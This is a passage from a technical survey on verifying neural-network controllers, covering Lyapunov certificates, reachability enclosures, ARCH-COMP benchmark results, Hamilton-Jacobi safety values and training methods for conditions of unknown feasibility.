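**Mixed-integer programming** encodes each ReLU with a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the constraints are z = y − s, 0 ≤ y ≤ Ua and 0 ≤ s ≤ −L(1 − a). When a is 1, s is zero and the output y equals z. When a is 0, the output is zero. The solver finds the largest value of V(x⁺) − V(x) in each cell of the state space, and a negative maximum proves that V falls throughout the cell. This encoding of the network is exact, but the solver can't represent a curved plant model directly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace the plant with linear upper and lower bounds in each cell, so the solver may overestimate the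 maximum and reject a valid V.

**Branch and bound with bound propagation** also splits boxes, but it computes bounds layer by layer through the network and can process many boxes at once on a graphics processor (GPU). A simple bound starts from the value at the centre of a box and assumes the steepest possible change on the way to a corner. Wei and colleagues tighten it by using the actual slope at the centre and a limit on how fast the slope can change. The error then shrinks with the square of the box's width. They use Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can't change faster than a set rate, so that they can get these limits from a formula. This restriction makes the networks less flexible but much easier to verify.

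### Why proofs fail near the target

V̇ is zero at the target, so no box that contains the target can pass a test for strictly negative values. Boxes close to the target can pass, but it would take infinitely many to cover every point around it. In the example at θ = 4, the boxes from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.05 to 0.1, and from 0.025 to 0.05 all pass, but each covers only half of the remaining distance. The margins also shrink near the target. At x = 0.001, V̇ is about −0.000001, which a solver's tolerance can easily exceed.

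Early methods avoided the problem by checking less. Chang and colleagues left out a small ball around the target, and a 2021 method by Dai and colleagues allowed small violations. Wu and colleagues showed that a proof that leaves out the ball still guarantees that trajectories reach it in finite time. Under mild conditions, they later stay in a neighbourhood of the target that can be made as small as desired by shrinking the ball. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also leave out a small neighbourhood, so their results do not strictly prove that the state settles at the target itself.

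Another option is to prove convergence inside the ball separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* computes a quadratic Lyapunov function from a linear approximation of the closed loop. The neural V is used to prove that the state enters the ball, and the quadratic function to prove that it then converges to the equilibrium. The quadratic proof needs an upper limit on the curvature of the closed loop. The paper uses the largest curvature among densely sampled states as this limit, so higher curvature between samples could invalidate the proof.

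*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* uses one Lyapunov function, V, throughout. It adds a quadratic term to the network and chooses that term so that V̇ is close to −α‖x‖² near the target, with α > 0. A formula then gives the radius of a ball in which V must decrease, so dReal only has to check the states outside the ball.

### Invariant sets under disturbances

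A persistent disturbance can keep the state from ever settling exactly at the target. Add a disturbance d of at most 0.1 in either direction to the example, so that ẋ = −x + 4x³ + d. The worst disturbance always pushes the state outward, which gives

V̇ ≤ −x² + 4x⁴ + 0.1|x|.

The right-hand side is negative for |x| between about 0.105 and 0.439. A state that starts within 0.439 of zero therefore ends up within about 0.105 of it and stays there. The disturbance reduces the provable region from 0.5 to 0.439 and weakens the guarantee from reaching the target to staying near it.

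Any level set with an edge in that range is also invariant. If the controller only has to keep the state within limits, it is enough to show that V falls everywhere on the edge of one level set inside C, because no trajectory can then leave the set. That level set is part of the controller's feasible region, whatever V does inside it.

Wei and colleagues verify a condition of this kind for disturbances whose size limit may depend on the state. They prove that V decreases throughout a level set, except inside a ball of radius μ, even under the worst disturbance. The condition uses the controller's output but not its derivative, so the policy may have kinks, as their ReLU controllers for a quadrotor and a robot arm do. By contrast, the quadratic proof near the target in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* requires the policy to be twice differentiable there.

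Random noise with no upper limit can eventually push the state out of almost any set. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) study noise that fades to zero at the target in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*. If V falls on average throughout the level set V ≤ c, a trajectory that starts at x₀ stays inside the set and settles at the target with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. With a quadratic V, this lower bound is 75% for a start halfway between the target and the edge of the set, and it drops to zero at the edge.

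### Results from 2026

Wei and colleagues tested six simulated systems on a desktop computer with one GPU. Each region size below is a fraction of a box of states chosen for that system. The times are for proving that a two-layer V decreases, which was the slowest part of the verification on most systems.

| System | States | Region with the linear regulator | Region with learned networks | Time with dReal | Time on the GPU |
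|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 23% | 72% | 16 minutes in two trials, over an hour in two | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 51% | 62% | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1% | 40% | 2 minutes in one trial, over an hour in three | 1.3 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.2% | 5.4% | over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | not reported | not reported | over 6 hours | 8 minutes |
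| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | not reported | not reported | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

The GPU explains only part of the speed. On an ordinary processor, the same algorithm took 89 seconds for the pole on a cart, while dReal had not finished after four hours. An established GPU verifier, α,β-CROWN, took 4 seconds on the pendulum but returned invalid numbers or an error on the other five systems.

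The guarantees are narrower than they appear in the table. They cover only sideways wind that accelerates the quadrotor by at most 0.003 m/s² and a disturbing force of at most 0.025 newtons on the robot arm. For the arm, the ball where V need not fall has a radius of 0.24, although the box extends only 0.5 to 0.6 from the target in each joint position. The algorithm also accepts a result when its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. For the quadrotor and arm, V only had to fall at 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the target, so a run that stopped by this rule could have missed a very slow rise in V.

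Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared forms of V on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, both with two states. After verifying a training box, they checked successive rings around it, without retraining either network, until a ring failed or they reached a set limit. The areas below, in the units of the two states, are averages over five runs. The times are for the pendulum and cover training, verification and expansion.

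| Form of V | Pendulum, before → after expansion | Path tracking, before → after expansion | Total time, pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 60 → 324 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 159 seconds |
| Plain ReLU network | 40 → 194 | 9.8 → 16.0 | 243 seconds |
| Convex network with an added L1 term | 50 → 256 | 8.7 → 13.0 | 239 seconds |
| PLNet | 132 → 821 | 13.6 → 24.2 | 259 seconds |

The PLNet's region on the pendulum grew sixfold without retraining, so the estimate limited to the training box had been far too small. The pendulum was an easy test, though, since its motor could produce about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. On the path-tracking vehicle, the quadratic function had by far the largest region after expansion, even though it has the simplest form. This is probably because it keeps a useful shape outside the training box, where a network has no data.

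If a verifier runs out of time, a statistical estimate of the largest V̇ can replace it, but the estimate provides a confidence level instead of a proof.

### Why a certified region may be small

A good controller can have a small certified region, because V may have the wrong shape or the verifier may be unable to prove a condition that holds.

When the controller limits the certified region, choosing a different V cannot enlarge it. In the example at θ = 4, trajectories from every initial state beyond 0.5 diverge, so only a better controller could enlarge the region. Simulations started just outside the certified region can reveal this limit. If they fail, the true region ends nearby, at least in those directions.

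The three-neuron loop from the second section shows the effect of a poor V. The function V = |x| falls only for |x| below 3/7, so it proves safety for about 45% of the safe starts. It treats both sides of zero alike, although all the failures are on the positive side. Setting V to x for positive x and 3|x|/7 for negative x expands the level set below 3/7 to the largest convex safe set, which covers 74% of the safe starts. A V that is high around the failing interval and low on both sides of it could add the safe starts above 4/7. Its level set would have two separate pieces, which is possible here because the state moves in jumps.

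*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* isolates the effect of V by keeping the system fixed. On the Van der Pol oscillator run backward in time, a standard test problem, a neural V gave a larger region than two quadratic ones and came close to the true region. The comparison by Ledesma Martin and Pauli is less clear because they trained a new controller with each V. Even so, the shape of V clearly limited their pendulum results before expansion. The verifier proved that V fell throughout a training box with an area of 576, apart from the small neighbourhood of the target, but the largest level set that fitted inside the box had an average area of 132 for the PLNet and 60 for the quadratic function.

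The linear regulator's certified region on the third-order system fills only 0.1% of the box, which also reflects V more than the controller. Wei and colleagues simulated the regulator from 200 starting points on the edge of the learned controller's certified region, which fills about 40% of the box, and only five runs were unstable. The regulator's true region is therefore probably hundreds of times larger than its certified one, although 200 runs under a single disturbance signal can't prove it.

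A loose verifier is easiest to recognise when another one succeeds on the same networks. For the pole on a cart, dReal alone would have certified nothing after four hours, while the branch-and-bound method needed 13 seconds. Without a second verifier, a thorough search for states where V rises can help. If it finds one, V or the controller needs to change. If it finds none, it makes sense to try smaller boxes or tighter bounds before retraining a controller that may already work.

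## What can reachability analysis prove about a whole range of conditions?

Forward reachability follows a whole box of operating conditions through the closed loop at once, without having to find a suitable function V as a Lyapunov proof does. At each step, it computes a set that contains every state the loop could be in. If none of these sets includes a violation, the controller meets its requirement from every condition in the box over the time span the calculation covers. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a related technique, instead finds the states from which at least one possible controller could stay safe.

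### How a box of conditions moves through the loop

Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute an enclosure, a simpler set that contains the exact one. In each control period, they

1. take the enclosure of the current states, which at the start is the box of operating conditions;
2. bound the network's output, which gives a set containing every command the network could issue from those states;
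3. push the states and commands through the plant model until the next command, allowing for every disturbance within its bounds;
4. check the new enclosure against the requirement.

If the plant moves continuously, step 3 also has to cover the time between commands, because a drone, for example, could dip below its minimum altitude and recover before the next command.

If the enclosure contains every reachable state at one step, pushing it through the loop gives a set that contains every reachable state at the next step, so the method misses none of them through the final step. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses two verdicts: PROVEN if the enclosures meet the requirement, and UNKNOWN if they don't, which can happen because the controller is unsafe or because the enclosures are too loose.

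For step 2, *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) replaces each neuron's activation function with a straight line plus an error interval. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3. Its output rises from 0 to 3 over that range, so the line has a slope of 3/4. The true output equals 0.75z + e for some e between 0 and 0.75. Linear layers need no approximation.

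The verifier α,β-CROWN also uses linear bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that it treats the network and the plant as one chain of elementary operations and finds linear functions that lie below and above the result over the whole box. Repeating this at each step gives the reachable sets.

### Four ways to store a set

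An **interval** enclosure stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable, so it is always an upright box.

A **zonotope** has a centre c and several vectors gᵢ, called generators. It contains every point c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, where each factor β can take any value from −1 to 1. Zonotopes are convex, and their sides don't have to line up with the coordinate axes.

A **polynomial zonotope** also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can be curved and non-convex. For example, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope can enclose this arc only by including some of the area around it.

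A **Taylor model** describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting conditions, plus an interval that bounds the error.

The three-neuron loop from the second section shows why the choice matters. From any start between −0.2 and 0.2, the plant doubles the state and the controller subtracts the same amount, so the next state is zero. Interval arithmetic bounds the doubled state and the command separately, each between −0.4 and 0.4, so it can only bound their sum between −0.8 and 0.8. One step later the interval extends past the limit of 1, and the verdict is UNKNOWN. A zonotope stores the state as 0.2β and the command as −0.4β with the same β, so the doubled state, 0.4β, and the command cancel.

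Shared factors also help with fixed parameters such as friction. If an interval method uses the full range from 0.3 to 0.7 independently at every step, its enclosure includes runs in which friction changes from step to step. A single factor shared by all the steps keeps friction constant within each run.

### Why enclosures grow

Suppose a loop rotates the state by 45° at each step, starting from an upright square centred on the origin with sides of length 2. The true set is always the same square at a different angle. After one step, its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2, so the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. An interval method keeps only that box, so the next step starts from the larger box and the sides grow by a factor of √2 again.

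After ten steps the true square has turned 450° and is back where it started, but the box's sides have grown 32-fold and its area 1,024-fold. If both coordinates must stay within 3, the true set always satisfies this easily, but the interval method can't prove it beyond the third step. A zonotope avoids this problem because rotating its generators gives the exact tilted square.

Nonlinear functions cause errors even when tools use zonotopes. Every ReLU neuron that could be either on or off adds an error term, and tools have to merge terms to keep the calculation manageable. The errors also compound, because a wider enclosure makes the next approximation looser.

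Xie and Alanwar study one source of this growth. Most tools for nonlinear plants use Taylor polynomials, which match a function near one point but can be far off elsewhere. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, a degree-10 Taylor polynomial with its error bound gives an enclosure about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and higher degrees make it even wider. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree approximates the function well across the whole interval, and its enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

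This difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. On an oscillator with a similar damping term, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev enclosure remained usable for all 100 steps and proved that both states stayed within 3.2 and ended within 0.5. The gain in region size was modest: with neural controllers and degree-4 polynomials, the largest starting box that the Chebyshev method could handle was 1.05 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor method's. These proofs apply to a discrete-time version of each plant, so a claim about the continuous plant would need a further error term.

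### What splitting buys and what it costs

When an enclosure is too loose, a tool can split the starting box and analyse the pieces separately. In the rotation example, dividing the square into 16 slices each way gives 256 small boxes. Each box still grows 32-fold in ten steps, but they start so small that they all stay within 3. Interval arithmetic therefore needs 256 analyses to prove what a zonotope proves in one. Dividing a six-dimensional box just as finely would require almost 17 million analyses.

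Splitting works better with polynomials, because halving the width of a piece divides the error bound of a degree-n polynomial by 2ⁿ⁺¹, or 64 for degree 5. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, expand a spacecraft's closed loop, including its network, as a Taylor polynomial in the starting state. Their program splits the starting region wherever the polynomial is too inaccurate. They then bound an outcome, such as the distance of closest approach, within each piece. Bounding the outcome suits spacecraft that arrive at different times from different starts, because a set of states at one fixed time would not describe those arrivals well. The plant and network must be smooth, which rules out ReLU networks.

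According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once and splits only those it has not yet settled.

### From verified boxes to an inner estimate

Each verified box lies inside the feasible region, so their union does too. The union can be non-convex, like the polytope maps in the second section.

In the three-neuron loop, the range of starts from −1 to 1 splits into 20 boxes of width 0.1. With enclosures that track how the command depends on the state, 18 of them pass. The other two, between 0.4 and 0.6, contain failing starts. Splitting each of those into ten gives 20 smaller boxes. Eight of these pass, and the other 12 each contain at least one failing start. After 40 analyses, the verified boxes cover 98% of the safe starts, whereas the largest convex safe set covers 74%.

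These boxes are safe forever because every start in them reaches exactly zero and stays there. In other loops, starts in a verified box may fail after the period that the proof covers. One common way to extend the proof is to show that the enclosure at the end of some control period lies inside the starting box, so the same argument applies again indefinitely. Another is to show that the enclosure lies inside a safe region already established with a Lyapunov function, so the Lyapunov proof covers all later times.

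### Four tools on twelve benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, whose falsification results appear in the third section, also has a category for proofs about neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from four tools, all run on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

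In the table, "falsified" means that the tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and a dash means that it reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, 3 controllers | 3 verified | 3 verified | 2 verified | 3 verified |
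| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | – | verified, 7.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | – | 2 verified, 2 falsified |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | falsified | verified, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, 2 controllers | 1 falsified, 1 unknown | 1 verified, 1 falsified | – | 1 verified, 1 falsified |
| Airplane | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
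| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | unclear | verified, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 58 min | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | – | not verified |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 7.6 s |
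| CartPole | verified for a smaller start, 227 s | unknown | – | – |

Of 23 instances, CORA verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. It first looks for failures with random simulations. If it finds one, it repeats that run with reachable sets, because rounding errors make an ordinary simulation unreliable as proof.

immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, while the other tools hold each command until the next sample. With continuous updates, the single pendulum's controller fails to reach its target range in time, although three tools proved that it succeeds with held commands. On attitude control, immrax's results table lists a failure, but the accompanying text claims a proof.

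The **quadrotor** has 12 state variables and has to climb to a set altitude within 5 seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to verify that it does, but only six of the variables vary at the start. The three positions and three velocities each range from −0.4 to 0.4, while all the angles and rotation rates are exactly zero, so the proof does not cover a quadrotor that starts with even a slight tilt. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes to prove the same result. JuliaReach succeeded only when each range was 1% as wide, which leaves a trillionth of the six-dimensional starting volume.

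In **CartPole**, a moving cart has to bring a pole almost exactly upright within 8 seconds and hold it there for 2 more. CORA verified this only after the starting box was shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of its four dimensions, which left 2.6% of the original volume. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a run has 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent commands make the enclosures grow too much.

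In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulations look stable, but its enclosure of the reachable states grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear requirement. The starting box also leaves little room for error, since the speed at its nearest and fastest corner is 0.396 and the limit there is 0.403. Even a small over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach verified a box with half the range of starting velocities in 7 seconds. The top starting speed in that box is only 0.198, which is consistent with the small margin being part of the problem.

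Most of the starting boxes in the competition are small. The unicycle's is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. Covering a region 1 wide in each position coordinate and 0.1 wide in heading and speed would take 40,000 such boxes. If each took CORA 8 seconds, the whole region would take almost four days without parallel computing, assuming that no box needed further splitting.

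### Training a controller to be easier to verify

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers on the same task. A robot starts at rest and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal area after 6 seconds. The standard controller learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other learned from sets of observations. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, but 2.3 seconds for the other. CROWN-Reach split the starting box into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the other.

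The training method comes from Wendl and colleagues. At each step, they replace the observed state with a small box around it, then pass that box through the network to get a zonotope of possible commands. The objective rewards good commands at the zonotope's centre and penalises its width. The penalty acts on every perturbation in the box at once, whereas adversarial training, the usual alternative, uses individual perturbations chosen to make the controller perform badly.

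Wendl and colleagues judged controllers by verified performance, a lower bound on the reward computed from reachable sets. They could verify their set-trained controllers for perturbations up to nine times as large as before. Adversarially trained controllers held up better against the attacks used in their training, but their verified performance was no better than that of standard controllers. The advantage of set training was not specific to zonotopes. In a separate test, all four tools verified the set-trained navigation controller, while only two verified the standard one.

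Narrowing the output set makes the enclosure tighter, but it also makes the network react less to changes in its input, and this weaker reaction can reduce performance. On a simple quadrotor that moves only up and down, the most robust controller climbed more slowly and reached its goal later. Wendl and colleagues report that such controllers can do worse than standard ones when perturbations are small or absent. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between robustness and performance. Training also takes about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long when only the policy uses sets, and about 4 to 5 times as long when the network that estimates future reward uses them too.

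CORA proved both navigation controllers safe from the same starting box, but nobody mapped how far either feasible region extends beyond it. The set-trained controller's faster verification therefore does not show that its region is larger. In Wendl and colleagues' example with small errors in the observed state, however, the standard controller hit the obstacle. If the requirement has to hold despite sensor errors of that size, the set-trained controller has an advantage beyond faster verification.

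### What the benchmarks leave out

The longest benchmark covers 40 seconds, and the cruise-control proof covers only the first 5 seconds after the car in front starts to brake. The enclosures have more time to grow in longer runs.

None of the controllers uses a camera. They have at most 12 inputs, while even the small taxiing network in the third section reads 128 pixels. Image inputs also require a model of how the image changes with the state, because the tool has to turn a set of positions into a set of images before it can bound the network's output.

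The competition's networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and its plants are fairly simple. CROWN-Reach's developers say that its network bounds scale to very large networks, but the competition does not test this in a closed loop. According to Wendl and colleagues, current tools can't handle the detailed physics simulators that reinforcement learning often uses, so they could test their method on those simulators only with attacks.

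A proof can also leave out disturbances that matter. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, a pilot responding to an instruction can choose from several accelerations. The tools simplified this by always using either the middle option or the one that brings the two aircraft closest together. For a starting climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system with the middle option but found a failure with the closest-approach option. JuliaReach tested only the middle option, so it reported the system as verified for that climb rate.

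Effects missing from the plant model raise the same problem, but engineers can't add a case to the analysis for an effect they don't know about. Wendl and colleagues point to methods that adjust a model until its reachable sets contain all the measurements from the real system. Such a model accounts for everything the engineers recorded, but may not account for a gust or a worn tyre that they never measured.

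## Did the controller fail, or was the condition impossible?

A controller can fail a test because it made a mistake that a better controller would have avoided, or because the condition was impossible for every controller. The test result looks the same in both cases. For example, with 40 m of gap on packed snow, the late-braking car from the first section crashes at both 14 and 18 m/s, but immediate braking would prevent only the crash at 14 m/s.

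If a better controller could have passed the test, retraining may fix the failure. If no controller could have passed, retraining won't help, and engineers have to exclude the condition from the operational design domain or change the vehicle, for example by fitting winter tyres. In either case, the condition stays outside the declared domain until a retrained controller passes.

In a deterministic simulation, one safe run by any controller proves that a condition is possible, at least for the length of the run. No number of failed runs proves that it is impossible, because an untried controller might succeed. Proving impossibility requires showing that every possible controller would fail.

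### The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works out the best result that any controller could achieve from each state. Let h(s) be positive when the state s breaks a requirement, and zero or negative otherwise. If a controller π starts in s and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its worst violation is

V(s, π) = max(k ≥ 0) h(sₖ).

The safety value is the smallest worst violation that any controller can achieve:

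V*(s) = min(π) V(s, π).

*Safe Score Matching* (2026), a paper on training policies for safe reinforcement learning, defines a controller's feasible region F(π) as the states where V(s, π) ≤ 0, and the largest feasible region F* as the states where V*(s) ≤ 0. A failed test means that V(s, π) is positive. Another controller could have passed if V*(s) is zero or negative, but none could if V*(s) is positive.

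In the braking example, h is the negative of the gap. At 14 m/s, the late controller's worst violation is 7.7 m, but the safety value is −7.3 m. The late controller is therefore at fault, because the best controller would keep a gap of at least 7.3 m. At 18 m/s, the safety value is 14 m, so even the best controller would need 14 m more room.

When there are disturbances, V* is defined for the worst ones within their bounds. Many papers reverse the signs, so negative values mark the unsafe states.

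### Working backward from failure

The safety value satisfies a recursion:

V*(s) = max{h(s), min(a) V*(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state after action a. The worst violation from s is either the current one or the worst later one, if the controller chooses its actions as well as possible. A solver starts with V₀ = h and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, Vₖ gives the smallest worst violation over the next k steps.

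Suppose the plant x⁺ = 2x + u from the second section must still satisfy |x| ≤ 1, but the command u is limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. Far from zero, the best command reduces the magnitude of the doubled state by 0.5. The state can stay within its limits for one step if 2|x| − 0.5 ≤ 1, which means |x| ≤ 0.75. For two steps the limit is 0.625, for three it is 0.5625, and it keeps falling towards 0.5. At 0.5 the strongest command can only hold the state in place, so F* runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

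From a start at 0.6, even the best controller takes the state to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.3, so failure is certain. A solver that stops after two rounds still labels the start possible. Each round gives an outer estimate of F*, so the solver can prove that a condition is impossible under the model, but not that it is possible.

Grid solvers store the value at each point of a grid over the state space and interpolate between points. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) reports that these solvers can directly handle up to about five state variables, and that numerical errors quickly accumulated in attempts to reach seven with a coarse grid. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) likewise puts the practical limit at just under six.

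For a plant that moves continuously, the recursion becomes a differential equation,

max{∂V/∂t + min(u) max(d) ∇V·f(x, u, d), h(x) − V} = 0,

with V = h at the final time. Here d is the disturbance, and ∇V·f is the rate of change of V, as in a Lyapunov proof.

### What learned approximations lose

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. The correct values are unknown, so the training loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the differential equation at randomly chosen states. A second term makes the network match h at the final time, because otherwise a constant function could satisfy the equation. Training begins at the final time and gradually extends to earlier ones. The network uses sine activations because the equation depends on the slopes of V, which ReLU networks represent poorly.

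Bansal and Tomlin tested DeepReach on a pursuit between two vehicles, described by three variables, for which an almost exact answer is known. The network misclassified 0.43% of the state space. They then added a third vehicle, bringing the problem to nine variables. DeepReach found starts from which the pursuer could force the other two vehicles to collide with each other. The common shortcut of analysing vehicles in pairs would label these starts possible, and engineers might then blame the controller for crashes it could not prevent.

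The network can handle more variables, but its accuracy is not guaranteed. Its value at any state can be too high or too low, and no exact solution was available to check it against in the nine-variable problem. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach uses data inefficiently and struggles with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints. Statistical tests can correct a learned region afterwards, but they shrink it.

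A safety critic is a network that estimates the value of an action by reinforcement learning. Its target is

Q*(s, a) = max{h(s), min(a′) Q*(f(s, a), a′)},

the smallest worst violation that is possible after action a in state s. The critic learns from recorded steps, so it needs no equations of motion. In *FAITH* (2026), by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, a second network proposes the next action a′, because a search over all actions is slow for a robot with many joints. If that network proposes a poor action, the critic overestimates the violation and may label a possible condition impossible.

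Critics usually also discount the future, which makes training more stable but can cause the opposite error. The discounted target is

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ·max{h(s), min(a′) Q(f(s, a), a′)},

where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose that h is −1 now, and that whatever the controller does, h becomes +1 after n steps and stays there. The discounted value is then 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, it is negative whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away, so even a perfectly trained critic would label the state feasible. For a controller that issues 50 commands a second, 69 steps is only 1.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat their critic as a practical estimate, not a certificate.

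### Why training on impossible conditions teaches nothing

Engineers often try to widen a policy's region by varying the training conditions. The most popular method, domain randomisation, draws each condition at random from a chosen range. Training then improves the average result, which rare conditions barely affect.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game called ToyLevels. A falling agent has to steer around obstacles. It starts in an easy area 90% of the time, in an impossible area 9.99% of the time, and in a hard but possible area 0.01% of the time. A million training runs would include about 100 from the hard area, and a policy that failed all of them would lose 0.01 percentage points of its average success rate.

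Adversarial training uses a second learner to pick the conditions where the policy does worst. This stops the policy from ignoring rare conditions, but the worst conditions are often impossible. Suppose a failed run scores −1 and a safe run scores 0:

| Policy | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Worst score overall | Worst score among possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails everywhere | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
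| Handles easy conditions | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Handles easy and hard conditions | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

All three policies have the same worst score overall, so that score can't be used to identify the best one. If the adversary keeps choosing the impossible condition, every run scores −1 whatever the policy does, so the gradient of the expected score is zero and the policy learns nothing. If the adversary can choose only possible conditions, the best policy scores higher than the others.

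Several methods avoid impossible conditions by using regret, the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score. An impossible condition has no regret because the best achievable score is also −1. A hard condition that the policy fails has a regret of 1. The best achievable score is unknown, so these methods have to estimate it. PAIRED does so by training a rival policy, but if both policies fail a hard condition, the estimated regret is zero and the condition looks impossible. FARR trains a new policy for each condition it considers. This takes a lot of computation, and the new policy may still fail on the hardest conditions.

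### How Feasibility-Guided Exploration works

So and colleagues propose a method that estimates, while training the policy, which conditions are possible. They describe each condition by parameters θ, which can set the starting state, the dynamics and the safety requirement. They treat θ as part of the state, like friction in the first section, so estimating the possible conditions becomes an ordinary safety-value problem. They aim to find the largest set of conditions in which a single policy can always stay safe.

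This definition allows the policy to use θ. A condition may therefore count as possible because a policy that knows the road friction can handle it, even if a car without a friction sensor could not.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw starting conditions from three sources. In the experiments, 88% came from an explore distribution, 10% from a rehearsal buffer and 2% from the original range.
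2. Run the policy and update it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Add every condition that produced a safe run to a permanent record.
4. Train a classifier to predict which conditions are possible.
5. Train another classifier to predict where the current policy will succeed, then add the recorded condition with the lowest prediction to the rehearsal buffer.

The possibility classifier can't simply learn from recent passes and failures, because only the passes are reliable labels. Its training data therefore mix two sources. A fraction α comes from the permanent record, always with the label "possible", and the rest comes from recent runs with whatever result they had. For a condition in the record, the ideal classifier outputs

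q(θ) = 1 − (1 − p(θ))ζ, with ζ = 1/[1 + (α/(1 − α))·(D(θ)/ρ(θ))].

Here p(θ) is the current policy's chance of success under condition θ, D(θ) measures how densely the record covers that condition, and ρ(θ) measures how densely the recent runs cover it.

Suppose the policy once handled a condition but now always fails it, so p = 0. With α = 0.5 and equal densities, q is 0.5, which just meets the experiments' threshold of 0.5. A classifier trained only on recent runs would output zero. But if recent runs cover the condition three times as densely as the record does, q falls to 0.25, and the classifier labels the condition impossible despite a recorded success. Raising α to 0.75 brings q back to 0.5.

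The explore distribution draws from the original range but keeps only conditions that the classifier labels impossible, so the policy gets more practice on conditions wrongly labelled impossible. In ToyLevels, once the classifier has recognised the easy area, about one explore draw in 1,000 is from the hard area. The hard area then comes up about nine times as often as under domain randomisation. Nearly 88% of all training runs still start from impossible conditions. Unlike an adversary that always picks the worst case, random sampling sometimes picks a hard condition that the policy can learn.

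The rehearsal buffer keeps the policy from forgetting conditions it has already solved. It stores all the weak spots found so far, so the policy trains against a mixture of them instead of only the latest one. In a simple two-player game where ordinary adversarial updates never converge, training against the mixture did.

### What the method achieved

So and colleagues compared their method with domain randomisation, a version of the adversarial method RARL, two curriculum methods and four methods based on regret or related measures. The five main tasks were:

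- ToyLevels;
- Dubins, in which a car shares a circular two-lane track with two others whose speeds vary;
- Hopper, in which a one-legged robot starts at different points on two platforms with a gap between them;
- Cheetah, in which a robot must keep its head within a band while the platform under it moves;
- FixedWing, in which an aircraft follows another and must stay within a cone-shaped region behind it.

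The researchers counted a condition as hard if domain randomisation failed there in every training run but some other method or run succeeded. They claim their method covers over 50% more of the hard conditions than the best existing method on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The adversarial method ranked second for hard conditions gained in three of the five tasks, but it also lost the most conditions that domain randomisation could handle.

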